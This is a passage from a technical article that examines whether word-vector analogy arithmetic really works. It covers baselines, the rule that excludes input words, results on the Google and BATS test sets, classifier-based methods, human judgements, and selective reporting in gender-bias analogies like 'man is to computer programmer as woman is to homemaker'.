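None of the baselines uses the offset from a to a* as intended, and the last one applies it in reverse. They can still return the right word if b* is very close to b. The vectors for "scream" and "screaming" are probably close together, for example, so a search near "scream" may return "screaming" whichever way the offset points. When a baseline does nearly as well as the offset method on some category, the offset method's high accuracy there is poor evidence that the offsets are parallel.

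Plurals were the most striking case. With the five-word window, taking the nearest neighbour of the singular noun gave the right plural 70 per cent of the time, and going in the opposite direction still gave it 45 per cent of the time. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) reports that the offset method beat the nearest neighbour by only about ten percentage points in this category. Linzen suggests that the plural questions may mostly measure whether plurals are close to their singulars. Sanderson's plurality test avoids this problem because it compares how far a noun and its plural each extend along cats minus cat, and two words that are merely close together would get nearly the same score.

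The offset method beat every baseline in every category, but the margins varied widely. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so the offset method's success there is much better evidence of a shared direction than its success where the baselines did well. Ignoring *a* worked better than using *b* alone in ten of the 14 categories. In the king question, ignoring *a* would mean adding "woman" to "king" without subtracting "man".

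Linzen gives overall scores for the offset method and its lead over two of the baselines. Subtracting one from the other gives the baselines' own scores:

| Window on each side | Offset method | Ignoring a | Nearest neighbour of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 5 words | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 10 words | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The two-word window is the worst of the three by the usual measure, but it has the largest lead over the baselines, so it provides the most evidence for consistent offsets. With the other two windows, a method that doesn't use *a* gets more than half as many answers right as the full method.

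The overall scores also hide differences between types of relation. The two-word window scored much higher than the ten-word window on verb pairs such as decrease : decreases (0.70 against 0.44), but much lower on American cities and their states (0.42 against 0.68). Linzen recommended reporting baselines alongside any analogy score, above all the nearest neighbour of b.

According to *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), the psychologists Sadler and Shoben suggested in 1993 that people might simply rank the possible answers by their similarity to b. This method is the same as Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline when the input words are excluded.

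### The formula without the exclusion rule

Linzen also ran the offset method exactly as the formula defines it, allowing every word in the vocabulary as an answer. The nearest word to the sum was b in 93 per cent of cases, a* in 5 per cent and never a. All other words, including the correct answers, made up the remaining 2 per cent or so. The usual answer to a question like Athens : Greece :: Oslo : ? would therefore be Oslo.

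Mikolov and colleagues wrote in 2013 that king - man + woman gives a vector closest to the vector for queen. Linzen didn't report results for this analogy separately, but in his vectors the same kind of claim, taken literally, would be false for almost every analogy in the Google set.

### Reversed questions

Linzen's last test reversed each question. For example, debug : debugging :: scream : ? became debugging : debug :: screaming : ?, with "scream" as the answer. This reverses both offsets but leaves them exactly as parallel as before, so accuracy should not change if it depends only on how parallel they are.

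The five-word example shows why it can. For woman : man :: queen : ?, the sum is queen - woman + man, or (5, -1, 2, -4, 0). King's similarity to this sum is 0.59, the same as queen's in the original question. But prince now ranks first at 0.83, above even the input word queen at 0.75. The gender offsets still have a cosine of 0.2, and only the competing words' scores have changed.

In Linzen's data, accuracy fell in most categories, by 11 percentage points on average. The largest fall was for American cities and states, from 69 to 17 per cent. Linzen attributes this to many cities sharing one state, which makes the offsets of two city-state pairs unlikely to match exactly. But mismatched offsets would affect both directions, so the scoring probably contributes too, because Illinois : Chicago :: California : ? has several reasonable answers and the test accepts only one.

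That doesn't explain the well-known capitals, where each country has one capital and accuracy still fell from 90 to 53 per cent. More generally, the categories in which the offset method lost most were usually also those in which the nearest-neighbour baseline lost most, with a correlation of 0.72 between the two changes across the 14 categories. The baseline ignores the offset, so much of the variation between the two directions seems to come from which words are near b.

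### How far accuracy falls with other vectors

Linzen trained his own vectors, but most people who try the king example download a ready-made set. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, tested the popular Google News vectors, which Church also used. The word2vec program and gensim, a widely used Python library, both exclude the input words from the answers, so Nissim and colleagues changed the code to allow them. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, had already allowed the input words in tests of GloVe vectors of three lengths. The table shows accuracy on the Google analogy set.

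| Vectors | Method | With the exclusion rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News, 300 numbers | Offset method | 74% | 21% |
| Google News, 300 numbers | Multiplicative (3CosMul) | 75% | 47% |
| GloVe, 50 numbers | Offset method | 46% | 30% |
| GloVe, 100 numbers | Offset method | 63% | 33% |
| GloVe, 300 numbers | Offset method | 72% | 19% |

The first two rows come from Nissim and colleagues and the other three from Schluter. Counting all 14 categories equally hardly changed Nissim and colleagues' figures. Allowing the input words still lowered the score from 71 to 21 per cent for the offset method and from 73 to 45 per cent for the multiplicative one. In their examples, the unrestricted test returns the input word b, such as "king" for the king question and "new" for short : shorter :: new : ?.

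These drops in accuracy are severe, but smaller than Linzen's. His vectors could have got at most about 2 per cent right without the rule, whereas the Google News vectors got 21 per cent. The training text and settings differ between the two, and neither paper tests which difference matters. We therefore can't say in general that the offset method always returns b, or that it is right a fifth of the time. But with all the vectors in these three papers, it gets most of the Google questions wrong once the input words are allowed.

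The multiplicative method does much better, with 47 per cent correct. Levy and Goldberg note that multiplying gives less weight to differences between large similarities and more to differences between small ones, which reduces the advantage b gets from its perfect similarity to itself. In the five-word example, king scores 0.93 to queen's 0.73 when one adds the similarities, but only 0.93 to 0.89 when one rescales and multiplies them. The 47 per cent is also the best evidence here in favour of the vectors, because it means that on almost half the questions the right word scores higher than every other word in the vocabulary without help from the exclusion rule. But it doesn't support the picture of a sum that lands on queen, because 3CosMul never computes a sum.

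Nissim and colleagues also tried a formula that Bolukbasi and colleagues devised in 2016 to look for gender bias. It compares the directions of offsets, but only for words within a set distance of b. It got 4 per cent of the questions right with the usual restrictions and 11 per cent without them. Nissim and colleagues expected it to do badly because it was not designed for questions with one correct answer.

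Schluter's figures also show that longer vectors depend more on the rule excluding the input words. Without it, the 50-number vectors lose 16 percentage points and the 300-number vectors lose 52, falling from the best of the three sets on the standard test to the worst on the unrestricted one. The standard score is therefore a poor guide to which word is nearest the sum, though this doesn't make long vectors worse for other work.

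### Schluter's case against the test

Schluter thinks the problem is more fundamental than the scoring. Training brings words with similar contexts close together, so "Dane", "Frenchman" and "Spaniard" should form one cluster, and "Danish", "French" and "Spanish" another. But she sees no reason why each word in the first cluster should have the same relative position as its counterpart in the second.

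She imagines swapping the vectors of two words for people in the first cluster, such as Dane and Frenchman, and leaving the language vectors unchanged. The cluster still contains the same points, so the average similarity within it doesn't change. But Danish : Dane :: French : Frenchman no longer works, because Dane and Frenchman now have each other's vectors. She concludes that when the analogies work, it is largely by chance.

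Her example shows that vectors can group similar words well and still fail at analogies, but not that training leaves the arrangement to chance. Skip-gram learns to predict a word's neighbours in the text, and "Dane" presumably occurs near "Copenhagen" more often than "Frenchman" does. The swap would therefore make the program's predictions worse, and further training would tend to undo it.

Her explanation of the wrong answers also goes further than the evidence. On the Google questions, the unrestricted method returned an input word between 15 and 60 per cent of the time, depending on the vectors, and in 99 per cent of those cases the word was b. She infers that a and a* are often so close together that the offset is nearly zero and adding it hardly moves the sum away from b. That may be true of many pairs, especially a noun and its plural, but b can also rank first when the offset is large.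 In the five-word example, woman minus man is about 80 per cent as long as the vector for king, and king still comes first. Linzen's baselines are also evidence against a negligible offset, since they would have matched the full method if adding the offset made no difference.

Rogers and colleagues support Schluter's view that the offset usually moves *b* very little. They repeated the unrestricted test on BATS, a set of 98,000 questions about 40 relations, and published the results for four groups of relations. In every group, *b* was the most common answer. The arithmetic almost never returned *a*, and it returned the correct word about as rarely.

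They also tested LRCos, a method that doesn't need the exclusion rule. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka published it in 2016, and it learns from many example pairs instead of one. For the king question, it trains a classifier to recognise words for women, using "sister", "wife" and similar words as examples. It then looks for a word close to "king" that the classifier accepts. Its accuracy was about the same with and without the rule, presumably because the classifier rejects "king". The vectors therefore contain information about gender, even where adding a single offset to "king" fails to reach "queen".

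Schluter also criticizes two other common practices. Researchers usually rescale all vectors to the same length before the test, which discards whatever the lengths encode. When she left the 300-number GloVe vectors at their original lengths, with the input words still barred as answers, accuracy fell from 72 to 65 per cent. She also distrusts the plots that often accompany analogy scores. In a two-dimensional plot made from just two groups of words, such as countries and capitals, the lines between partners tend to look parallel simply because each group clusters together.

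### Whether the four words must differ

The obvious defence of the exclusion rule is that an analogy normally has four different terms. Nobody who understands the question would answer that man is to woman as king is to king. Nissim and colleagues point out that Peter Turney's formal definition of analogy indirectly requires b and b* to differ, and that every question in the Google set, together with its expected answer, contains four different words. On this view, the rule removes only answers that are certain to be wrong. Rumelhart and Abrahamson likewise kept the question words off their students' lists in 1973.

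Linzen accepts that people would exclude the input words too, but he argues in a footnote that building this rule into the search makes the solver better while making its success harder to interpret as evidence about the geometry of the vectors. This seems right. The rule is sensible for a program that has to complete analogies, but if a teacher wants to show that king - man + woman lands on queen, it excludes the word most likely to be nearer to the result than queen is.

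The defence has some force, because queen still has to be closer to the sum than every word except the three inputs. In Linzen's experiment, the offset method also found the right word far more often than the nearest-neighbour baseline did. A teacher could fairly say that queen is the closest word to the sum once the input words are set aside. The comparison with plain king would make the example more convincing, because it shows whether the offset improved queen's rank.

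Sometimes an input word is the right answer. Rogers and colleagues give the example snow : white :: sugar : ?, where the answer, "white", is already in the question. The same can happen in BATS with countries and their languages, or with animals and their young. Excluding input words guarantees a wrong answer in these cases. This exclusion probably explains an unexpected result in their data: accuracy rises as a* and b* become more similar, but drops when they are nearly or exactly identical.

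Nissim and colleagues add examples of words with two uses, such as "split", which is its own past tense, and "Singapore", which is both a country and its capital. They also discuss man : woman :: doctor : ?, where standard code can't return "doctor" because it excludes the input words. They say this rule was not common knowledge even among researchers, judging by the responses to an early version of their paper.

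### Checks that don't search for the nearest word

Without the exclusion rule, the test still only ranks words, and even if "queen" came first, that wouldn't show that the sum is a good substitute for its vector. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about word2vec, then describes an experiment that allows a more direct check. Its vectors are the parameters of whole neural networks, so the researchers can add and subtract them, run the resulting network, and see whether it computes the function they predicted. Word vectors can't be checked this way because a point between words isn't a program that can be run.

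Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the arithmetic on the activations of large language models, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations for each of the 905 words in the Google analogy set, computed b - a + a* (king - man + woman, for example), and had a second model, trained to describe activations, describe the result. They did this with four models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 30,176 analogies. The descriptions could include the input words.

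With activations taken at the word itself, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the target, b*. They named b in 45 to 78 per cent of cases and a* in 27 to 34 per cent, but hardly ever a, the subtracted word. A description of b alone might also mention the target, as when a description of "Baghdad" mentions Iraq. In analogies where that never happened, 77 to 82 per cent of the descriptions still named the target.

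This is good evidence that the sum carries information about the target that b alone does not. It doesn't show which word is nearest, because one description can name both king and queen. The describing model also produces free text, so it may have filled in some targets from an incomplete hint. These activations, taken from partway through large transformers, are also very different from the word vectors of 2013.

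## How the method does on relations other than gender

Most of the scores so far come from the Google analogy set, which is largely about capitals, cities and grammatical endings. Teachers usually mean the king example to stand for relations in general. If a fixed step leads from man to woman, perhaps another leads from player to team, or from sofa to couch. But the Google set covers too few relations to show whether gender is typical.

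Church tested the Google News vectors on 190 analogies from the SAT, the American college admission test, such as audacious : boldness :: sanctimonious : hypocrisy. The vectors got 1 per cent of them right, and the correct word was among the top 20 candidates only 10 per cent of the time. The exam is easier because students choose from five printed pairs, whereas Church made the program search its whole vocabulary.

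### The Bigger Analogy Test Set

Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, introduced BATS, a test with equal numbers of questions for 40 relations. Each relation has 50 word pairs, and joining every pair to the other 49 gives 2,450 questions per relation, or 98,000 in all. (Their paper gives 99,200, which doesn't match this arithmetic.) The relations fall into four groups of ten:

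| Group | What it covers | Examples | GloVe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | Grammatical forms of one word | student : students, strong : stronger, follow : followed | 60% |
| Encyclopedic | Facts about the world | Athens : Greece, dog : bark, blood : red, actor : actress | 32% |
| Lexicographic | Relations between meanings | sofa : couch, up : down, car : engine, player : team | 11% |
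| Derivational | New words made with prefixes and suffixes | life : lifeless, create : recreate, argue : argument | 10% |

The accuracies are for the offset method with the exclusion rule and come from *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016), a second paper by the same three researchers. Gender is one of the ten encyclopedic relations and makes up 2.5 per cent of BATS, almost the same share as in the Google set.

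Gladkova and colleagues tried to keep ambiguous words out of the grammar questions. The Google set includes pairs like walk : walks, which could be verbs or nouns, so they dropped words that WordNet, a database of English words, lists under more than one part of speech. Unlike Google's scorers, they accepted any good answer when a question about meaning had several, so "mammal" and "canine" both count as categories for a dog.

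Even so, their GloVe vectors scored 80.4 per cent on the Google set but only 28.5 per cent on BATS. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar contrast, 75 per cent against less than 30, as a sign that evidence of linear structure depends on the model, the test set and the relation. The 75 per cent figure comes from the original GloVe vectors, so comparing 80.4 with 28.5 per cent is fairer because both scores come from the same set of vectors. That comparison shows a slightly larger drop.

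Much of that drop comes from the different mix of questions in the two tests. Half of BATS is derivational and lexicographic relations, where accuracy is about 10 per cent. The Google set has no lexicographic relations, and the two categories most like the derivational group, adverbs and prefixed opposites, make up only 9 per cent of its questions. Those two categories were also among the three weakest in Church's figures.

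Gladkova and colleagues also report the accuracy on each relation of vectors made by compressing word counts. The best of these models averaged 22 per cent. It got 77 per cent on capitals, 71 per cent on regular plurals and 25 per cent on gender, but 3 per cent on animal sounds and 0 per cent on both animal homes (fox : den) and adding -less (life : lifeless). Gender tied for twelfth among the 40 relations. Among the 20 that concern meaning rather than word forms, it came fourth, behind capitals, opposites like up : down, and the languages of countries.

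The poor derivational scores surprised the researchers. Rare words may explain some of these scores but not all, because accuracy was only 2 per cent on pairs like provide : provider, whose words are about as common as those in the gender pairs. A typical mistake on the semantic questions was to answer cherry : red :: potato : ? with "potatoes". Gladkova and colleagues suggest also barring other forms of the input words, which would extend the exclusion rule.

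### What the offset adds for each relation

Linzen's baselines showed that a high score may only mean that a relation's words are close together. In *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality* (2017), Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov therefore measured how much the arithmetic improves on a search for neighbours. They pooled 152,251 questions in 147 categories from four test sets, including Google's and BATS, and used word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia.

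They scored each question by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if third, and so on. For a baseline, they ranked the vocabulary by similarity to b and again by similarity to a*, and kept whichever list put the right word higher. (Linzen's nearest-neighbour baseline used only b.) The gain from the arithmetic is then:

$$
\text{gain} = \frac{1}{\text{rank by the offset method}} - \frac{1}{\text{better of the two neighbour ranks}}
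$$

The offset method does well on the king question by this measure. In Church's table for the Google News vectors, "kings" is closer than "queen" to "king", and "princess" is closer than "queen" to "woman". "Queen" therefore ranks second at best in either neighbour list, which gives a baseline of 1/2 or less. The offset method ranks it first, so the gain is at least 1/2.

The next table gives average reciprocal ranks from Finley and colleagues for a few categories.

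| Relation | Test set | Neighbours only | Offset method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals | Google | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Male and female | Google | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Male and female | BATS | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Plural nouns | Google | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Opposite directions | SemEval | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The arithmetic improves the score far more for capitals than for gender. It helps little with plurals because their score is already high without it. It lowers the score for opposite directions, presumably because nothing makes the step from "up" to "down" point the same way as the step from "left" to "right".

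The average gain was 0.42 for relations that involve named things, mostly places and people, 0.35 for inflections and 0.11 for derivations. For the remaining 95 categories, which cover the meanings of ordinary words, it was zero. Finley and colleagues point out that male-female pairs are the only relation in this last group with a clear gain. They ask whether a preference for easy tasks has shaped what the field believes about word vectors. On their evidence, the king example is a poor guide to how the method does on synonyms, parts and wholes, or causes and effects.

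The choice of words also matters within a relation. Both gender rows in the table cover the same relation, but the score falls from 0.93 with Google's 23 pairs to 0.56 with the 50 pairs in BATS. Finley and colleagues want to explain the differences between relations, but they accept that differences due to word choice can be larger.

Finley and colleagues explain the result for gender by the fact that English marks it in pronouns. "Queen" appears near "she" and "her", "king" appears near "he" and "his", and the same few words distinguish "actress" from "actor". When a small, regular set of neighbours accounts for the difference between two words, subtracting one vector from the other isolates that difference fairly cleanly. Inflections have equally regular effects on the surrounding grammar. The explanation for capitals is that a name like "Amsterdam" refers to one place, so it appears in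 more uniform contexts than "dog", which refers to millions of animals. This account is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because Finley and colleagues didn't count the distinguishing neighbours for each relation.

Even gender pairs can involve relations other than gender. *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain* (Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier, 2017) gives the example brother : sister :: husband : wife, from the Google set. Both pairs match a male word with a female one, but the first pair are siblings and the second are spouses. The offset method works here only if the shared gender relation outweighs these differences. The king analogy has the same complication, because a queen is often the king's wife, while "man" and "woman" don't imply marriage.

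Newman-Griffis and colleagues wrote 61,250 analogy questions about 25 medical relations, such as that between a drug and its trade name. Accuracy was below 10 per cent for most relations. Many medical terms are phrases, which they represented by averaging the vectors of the words, but accuracy was not consistently higher on the few questions they could write with single words.

### Close answers are easier to find

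Rogers and colleagues sorted the BATS questions by the similarity between b and the correct answer, b*. This table combines some of their groups and shows the offset method's accuracy with the Google News vectors, with the input words excluded:

| Similarity of b and b* | Share of questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 36% | 2% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17% | 6% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 18% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 18% | 58% |
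| 0.7 to 0.8 | 10% | 78% |
| 0.8 and above | 2% | 84% |

Church gives the similarity of king and queen in the same vectors as 0.65. Only about 30 per cent of the BATS questions fall in that similarity band or a closer one, so the famous pair is closer together than most. With GloVe vectors, accuracy also rises with similarity, from 1 per cent for the most distant answers to 86 per cent for the closest.

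Rogers and colleagues argue that better training can't remove this limit. A word takes part in hundreds of relations, and its vector can't be close to those of all its partners at once. "King" would need "queen", "kings", "throne", "crown" and "kingdom" as immediate neighbours, and every other word would need its own set. On this view, an analogy score partly reflects whether the test uses relations whose words happen to be close in that space.

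The table doesn't prove that closeness itself causes the success. Inflected forms of a word are both close together and grammatically regular, so either property could be responsible. The capitals are also a partial exception. In Finley and colleagues' data, the right word was usually well down both neighbour lists, and adding the offset brought it to the top almost every time, so the direction clearly matters for that relation.

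In another example, Rogers and colleagues asked for the counterpart of "marry" ten times, always expecting "remarry", and changed only the example pair. Apply : reapply gave the right answer. Tell : retell gave "betrothed", acquire : reacquire gave "fiancée", appear : reappear gave "marries", and adjust : readjust gave "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same throughout, so the different answers must have come from differences in the example pairs' offsets. The margins were small, however. With invest : reinvest, "marries" scored 0.59 and "remarry" 0.57. The answer can therefore depend on which example pair is chosen, although ten questions about one verb are too few to show how common this is.

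### Learning a relation from many pairs

Drozd and colleagues think many of these failures come from the search method, not the vectors. A single example pair adds its own peculiarities to the sum, such as the other uses of "queen". They tested two methods that learn from a list of example pairs. For each relation in BATS, they held back two pairs at a time as test questions and trained the methods on the other 48.

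The simpler method averages the offsets of the n example pairs and adds the result to b:

$$
b^* = \underset{x \in V}{\arg\max}\ \cos\left(x,\ b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a^*_i - a_i)\right)
$$

If the pairs share an offset and differ only through random quirks, the quirks should largely cancel. (Drozd and colleagues believed that nobody had explored this before, but Mikolov and colleagues had averaged ten pairs in the first word2vec paper.)

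The other method, LRCos, uses its classifier in place of the offset. For gender, the male words in the examples and some random words serve as counterexamples to the female ones. Logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, estimates the probability that a word belongs to the target class, and each candidate's score is this probability multiplied by its similarity to b:

$$
\text{score}(x) = P(x \text{ is in the target class}) \times \cos(x, b)
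$$

"Kings" is closer to "king" than "queen" is, but it should get a low probability. The table compares the methods on BATS, using skip-gram vectors:

| Group | One offset | Average offset | Classifier (LRCos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 61% | 70% | 87% |
| Encyclopedic | 27% | 35% | 44% |
| Derivational | 11% | 15% | 46% |
| Lexicographic | 9% | 10% | 15% |

The derivational row best supports Drozd and colleagues' reply. Accuracy on the same vectors rises from 11 to 46 per cent when the method changes, so the vectors must contain much information about prefixes and suffixes that a single offset doesn't capture. A low score for the offset method therefore doesn't show that a relation is absent from the vectors.

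The middle column is less encouraging for the arithmetic. If the only problem were noise in single pairs, averaging 48 of them should have solved it, but for derivations it adds just 4 percentage points. Drozd and colleagues found the same pattern in Russian, where nouns change form according to their role in the sentence. Averaging raised accuracy on six such forms from 18 to 19 per cent, while the classifier raised it to 43 per cent. Apparently, many of the relations the arithmetic misses can be recognised in the vectors but are not a constant step from one word to its partner.

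Given pairs like ask : asks, the classifier answered "happen" with "realizes", which has the right ending but is the wrong verb. It helps little with synonyms, because "couch", "automobile" and "faithful" share no class it could learn. In both English and Russian, it needs a list of examples, about 50 in the Russian tests, before its accuracy levels off.

It does much better than the offset method where the target words form a clear class. With count-based vectors, accuracy on people and their occupations rose from 11 to 52 per cent. The offset method often answered Aristotle : philosopher :: Bach : ? with the name of another composer, because the nearest neighbours of "Bach" are names like "Handel" and "Beethoven". Ambiguous words caused other mistakes. For example, lion : pride :: bird : ? produced "ambition" instead of "flock".

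Newer vectors have changed some of these results. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2024) gives BATS scores for embeddings from large language models. With OpenAI's ada-002, the plain offset method got 76 per cent on inflections and 68 per cent on derivations, but only 12 per cent on encyclopedic and 10 per cent on lexicographic relations. Google's PaLM-Gecko had similar scores. One likely reason for the improvement on derivations is that these models split words into pieces, so "recreate" can share a piece with "create", whereas word2vec treats the two as unrelated strings. Size alone doesn't guarantee this improvement, since embeddings from the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 got only 27 per cent on derivations and did even worse on relations of meaning.

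*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes the same divide in three recent models, using a version of BATS with 100 pairs per relation. Inflectional and derivational relations had an exact linear form, while the other two groups did not. The paper connects this with the number of words that can complete a pair, since "student" has one plural but a player can belong to many teams. But a linear relation can be more complicated than adding a fixed offset, so the king arithmetic may not work even for inflectional and derivational relations.

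### Which relations fit a parallelogram in human judgement

A single approved answer may also be a poor standard for analogies. Peterson and colleagues instead compared the vectors with people's judgments. They recruited 823 people online, excluded 158 who failed attention checks, and had the rest rate from 1 to 7 how similar the relationships in two word pairs were. They checked whether the ratings rose with the cosine similarity of the two offsets, as the parallelogram model predicts.

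Among the relations tested, the model did best on pairs of people and their tools, like farmer : tractor and conductor : baton. It failed on synonyms (car : auto), contrasts (old : young) and pairs in which the second word names something the first lacks (harmony : discordant). The vectors of synonyms are close together, so the offset between them is short and its direction may mean very little. Comparing the length of the offsets as well as their direction improved the results for contrasts and for pairs like harmony : discordant.

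Gender was not among the ten types of relation in this experiment, so the results don't show where king and queen would rank. But in an earlier experiment, Peterson and colleagues had used king : queen :: prince : ? and sister : brother :: aunt : ? as attention checks, on the assumption that anyone paying attention would get them right. On the real questions, the most popular answer accounted for only about half of the responses on average. Similarity to b alone predicted the full range of answers slightly better than the parallelogram did.

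Human judgements of similarity also sometimes depended on which word pair came first, whereas the cosine between two offsets is the same in either order. People who saw angry : smile before exhausted : run rated the similarity of the relationships 4.76, and those who saw them in reverse order rated it 2.36. The first order suggests that an angry person doesn't want to smile and an exhausted one doesn't want to run. The reverse order suggests that running causes exhaustion, which has no parallel in smiling and anger. Order had a significant effect in 75 of 500 comparisons, compared with about 25 expected by chance. A word pair can express several relations, and people choose one according to context, but the pair's offset in a fixed set of vectors stays the same.

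*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* defends the model by suggesting that people may be poor at completing analogies. On Peterson and colleagues' problems, raters preferred language models' answers to people's, and the preferred answers came closer to completing a parallelogram. Adjusting GloVe to fit parallelograms better made it predict human ratings better. These results are good evidence that parallel offsets are one mark of a good analogy, even when people's answers depart from them, but they don't explain why ordinary word vectors so often fail on synonyms and on parts and wholes.

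## Man is to doctor as woman is to nurse: selective queries and reports

The questions in the Google set and BATS have answers written in advance. In 2016, researchers began using word vectors to complete analogies with no agreed answer, such as man : woman :: doctor : ?, and treating the results as evidence of sexism in the training text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) put the best-known example in their title, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, and point out that the Google News vectors that match king with queen also match computer programmer with homemaker, and pair father : doctor with mother : nurse.

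Recent papers still use these examples. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) cites the homemaker analogy to show that word2vec captures stereotypes. *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025) has students query man : woman :: surgeon : ?, prints the single answer "nurse" (0.647), and attributes it to stereotypes in the training text.

Word vectors absorb stereotypes, but analogies like these are weak evidence that they do. A researcher looking for a striking example can change the apparent finding by choosing which question to ask, which search settings to use, or which of the resulting words to report.

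### How Bolukbasi and colleagues generated pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues' main experiment left little room for choosing questions. Instead of giving the program three words and asking for a fourth, they gave it only "he" and "she" and had it search for whole pairs with a parallel offset. With he and she as a and a*, each candidate pair gets this score:

$$
S(b, b^*) = \begin{cases} \cos(a^* - a,\ b^* - b) & \text{if } |b^* - b| \le \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
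$$

The cosine measures how nearly parallel the two offsets are. The threshold δ (delta) rejects pairs whose words are too far apart. Without it, the best partner for almost any word b would be "her", because "her" is so much more feminine than most words. The researchers set δ to 1, which they found often worked well. Since all their vectors have length 1, two words pass if their cosine similarity is at least 0.5, which means the angle between them is 60 degrees or less. King and queen pass, since Church's similarity of 0.65 puts them √(2 - 2 × 0.65), or about 0.84, apart.

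The researchers also limited the vocabulary to 26,377 entries by taking the 50,000 most frequent and dropping any that contained capitals, digits or punctuation or were 20 or more characters long. For each of the 150 highest-scoring pairs, they asked ten people in the United States whether the pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. At least half the raters judged 72 of the pairs appropriate, including queen and king, and 29 stereotyped, including nurse and surgeon.

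This is much better evidence than one chosen question, because the program proposed the pairs and outsiders judged them. It also supports the king example in one respect, because the search found, without anyone supplying the word "king", that queen minus king is among the offsets most nearly parallel to she minus he.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also ranked pairs by how nearly they complete a parallelogram with he and she. They removed pairs with explicitly gendered words from both rankings and compared the top 100 of each. Only the parallelogram ranking's top 100 included pairs such as east and west, eight and seven, and thousands and tens. A likely reason is that she and he are close together, so the offset between them is short. Any two neighbouring words also have a short offset, so they nearly complete the parallelogram whichever way that offset points.

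The title analogy, the paper's most famous example, came from a single query that somebody chose, not from either ranking. Nissim and colleagues note that the ordinary offset method returns "homemaker" for man : woman :: computer programmer : ?. The search for pairs could not have found it, because "computer programmer" is only the 57,255th most frequent entry and falls outside the 50,000-word limit.

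### Which question to ask

Small changes in wording can change the answer to an analogy. With the Google News vectors and the exclusion rule, he : she :: doctor : ? gives "nurse", but man : woman :: doctor : ? gives "gynecologist". Bolukbasi and colleagues report "nurse" for he and she and for father and mother. Others often quote the analogy with man and woman, and *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) credits that version to Bolukbasi and colleagues. The standard method therefore doesn't produce the most familiar form of the example with these vectors.

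The homemaker analogy is just as sensitive. In their first preprint, Nissim and colleagues replaced "computer programmer" with "programmer", and "homemaker" fell to 165th place. With "coder", "developer" or "hacker", it was not even in the top 10,000. ("Developer" can also mean someone who builds houses, which may partly explain that fall.) If the analogy revealed a general belief about who writes software, it should still hold when the term is replaced with a near-synonym. However, the test doesn't show that the vectors are gender-neutral for programmers, because the preprint doesn't list the words that replaced "homemaker".

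"Homemaker" was also a likely answer from the start. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations by how far each lies along the direction from "he" to "she," "homemaker" came first, ahead of "nurse" and "receptionist." Any query that adds a feminine offset to an occupation therefore favors "homemaker."

It is also hard to know what an unbiased answer would be. For he : she :: actor : ?, it is "actress". English has no feminine form of "computer programmer", so the obvious neutral answer is "computer programmer", which the exclusion rule forbids. Nissim and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't ask a question whose expected answer is an input word when the code can't return input words, or at least shouldn't blame the vectors for the result.

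Researchers also tend to ask in the direction that fits the stereotype. They pair "man" with a prestigious job and look for the counterpart for "woman", and seldom ask the reverse (woman : man :: doctor : ?). The two queries can return quite different lists.

### Which settings to use

When Nissim and colleagues allowed the input words as answers, the offset method returned "doctor" for man : woman :: doctor : ? and "computer programmer" for the computer programmer question. Levy and Goldberg's multiplicative method did the same.

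These results show that the standard code hid the top-ranked word, but they don't show that the vectors are unbiased. Linzen found that the unrestricted offset method usually returns b, here "doctor", so it would probably do so whatever two words replaced man and woman. Nissim and colleagues themselves warn in the preprint that reporting only "doctor" gives an incomplete picture.

"Homemaker" came second to the input word in the unrestricted search, as "queen" does in the king question. Anyone who dismisses the homemaker analogy because of the exclusion rule therefore cannot consistently accept the king analogy as proof that the sum lands on the right word. One advantage of the king question is that everyone can agree on the answer before running the search.

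The preprint's longer lists of answers are more informative than any single word:

| Rank | man : woman :: doctor : ? | woman : man :: doctor : ? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doctor | doctor |
| 2 | gynecologist | physician |
| 3 | nurse | doctors |
| 4 | doctors | surgeon |
| 5 | physician | dentist |
| 6 | pediatrician | cardiologist |
| 7 | nurse practitioner | neurologist |
| 8 | obstetrician | neurosurgeon |
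| 9 | ob-gyn | urologist |
| 10 | midwife | Doctor |

"Doctor" comes first in both lists, but nurses and midwives appear only in the first, and surgeons and cardiologists only in the second. That looks like a real difference in how the vectors associate medical jobs with gender. Some of it reflects the sex of the patients, because gynecologists treat women and most of a urologist's patients may well be men. The preprint doesn't separate this from the sex of the staff.

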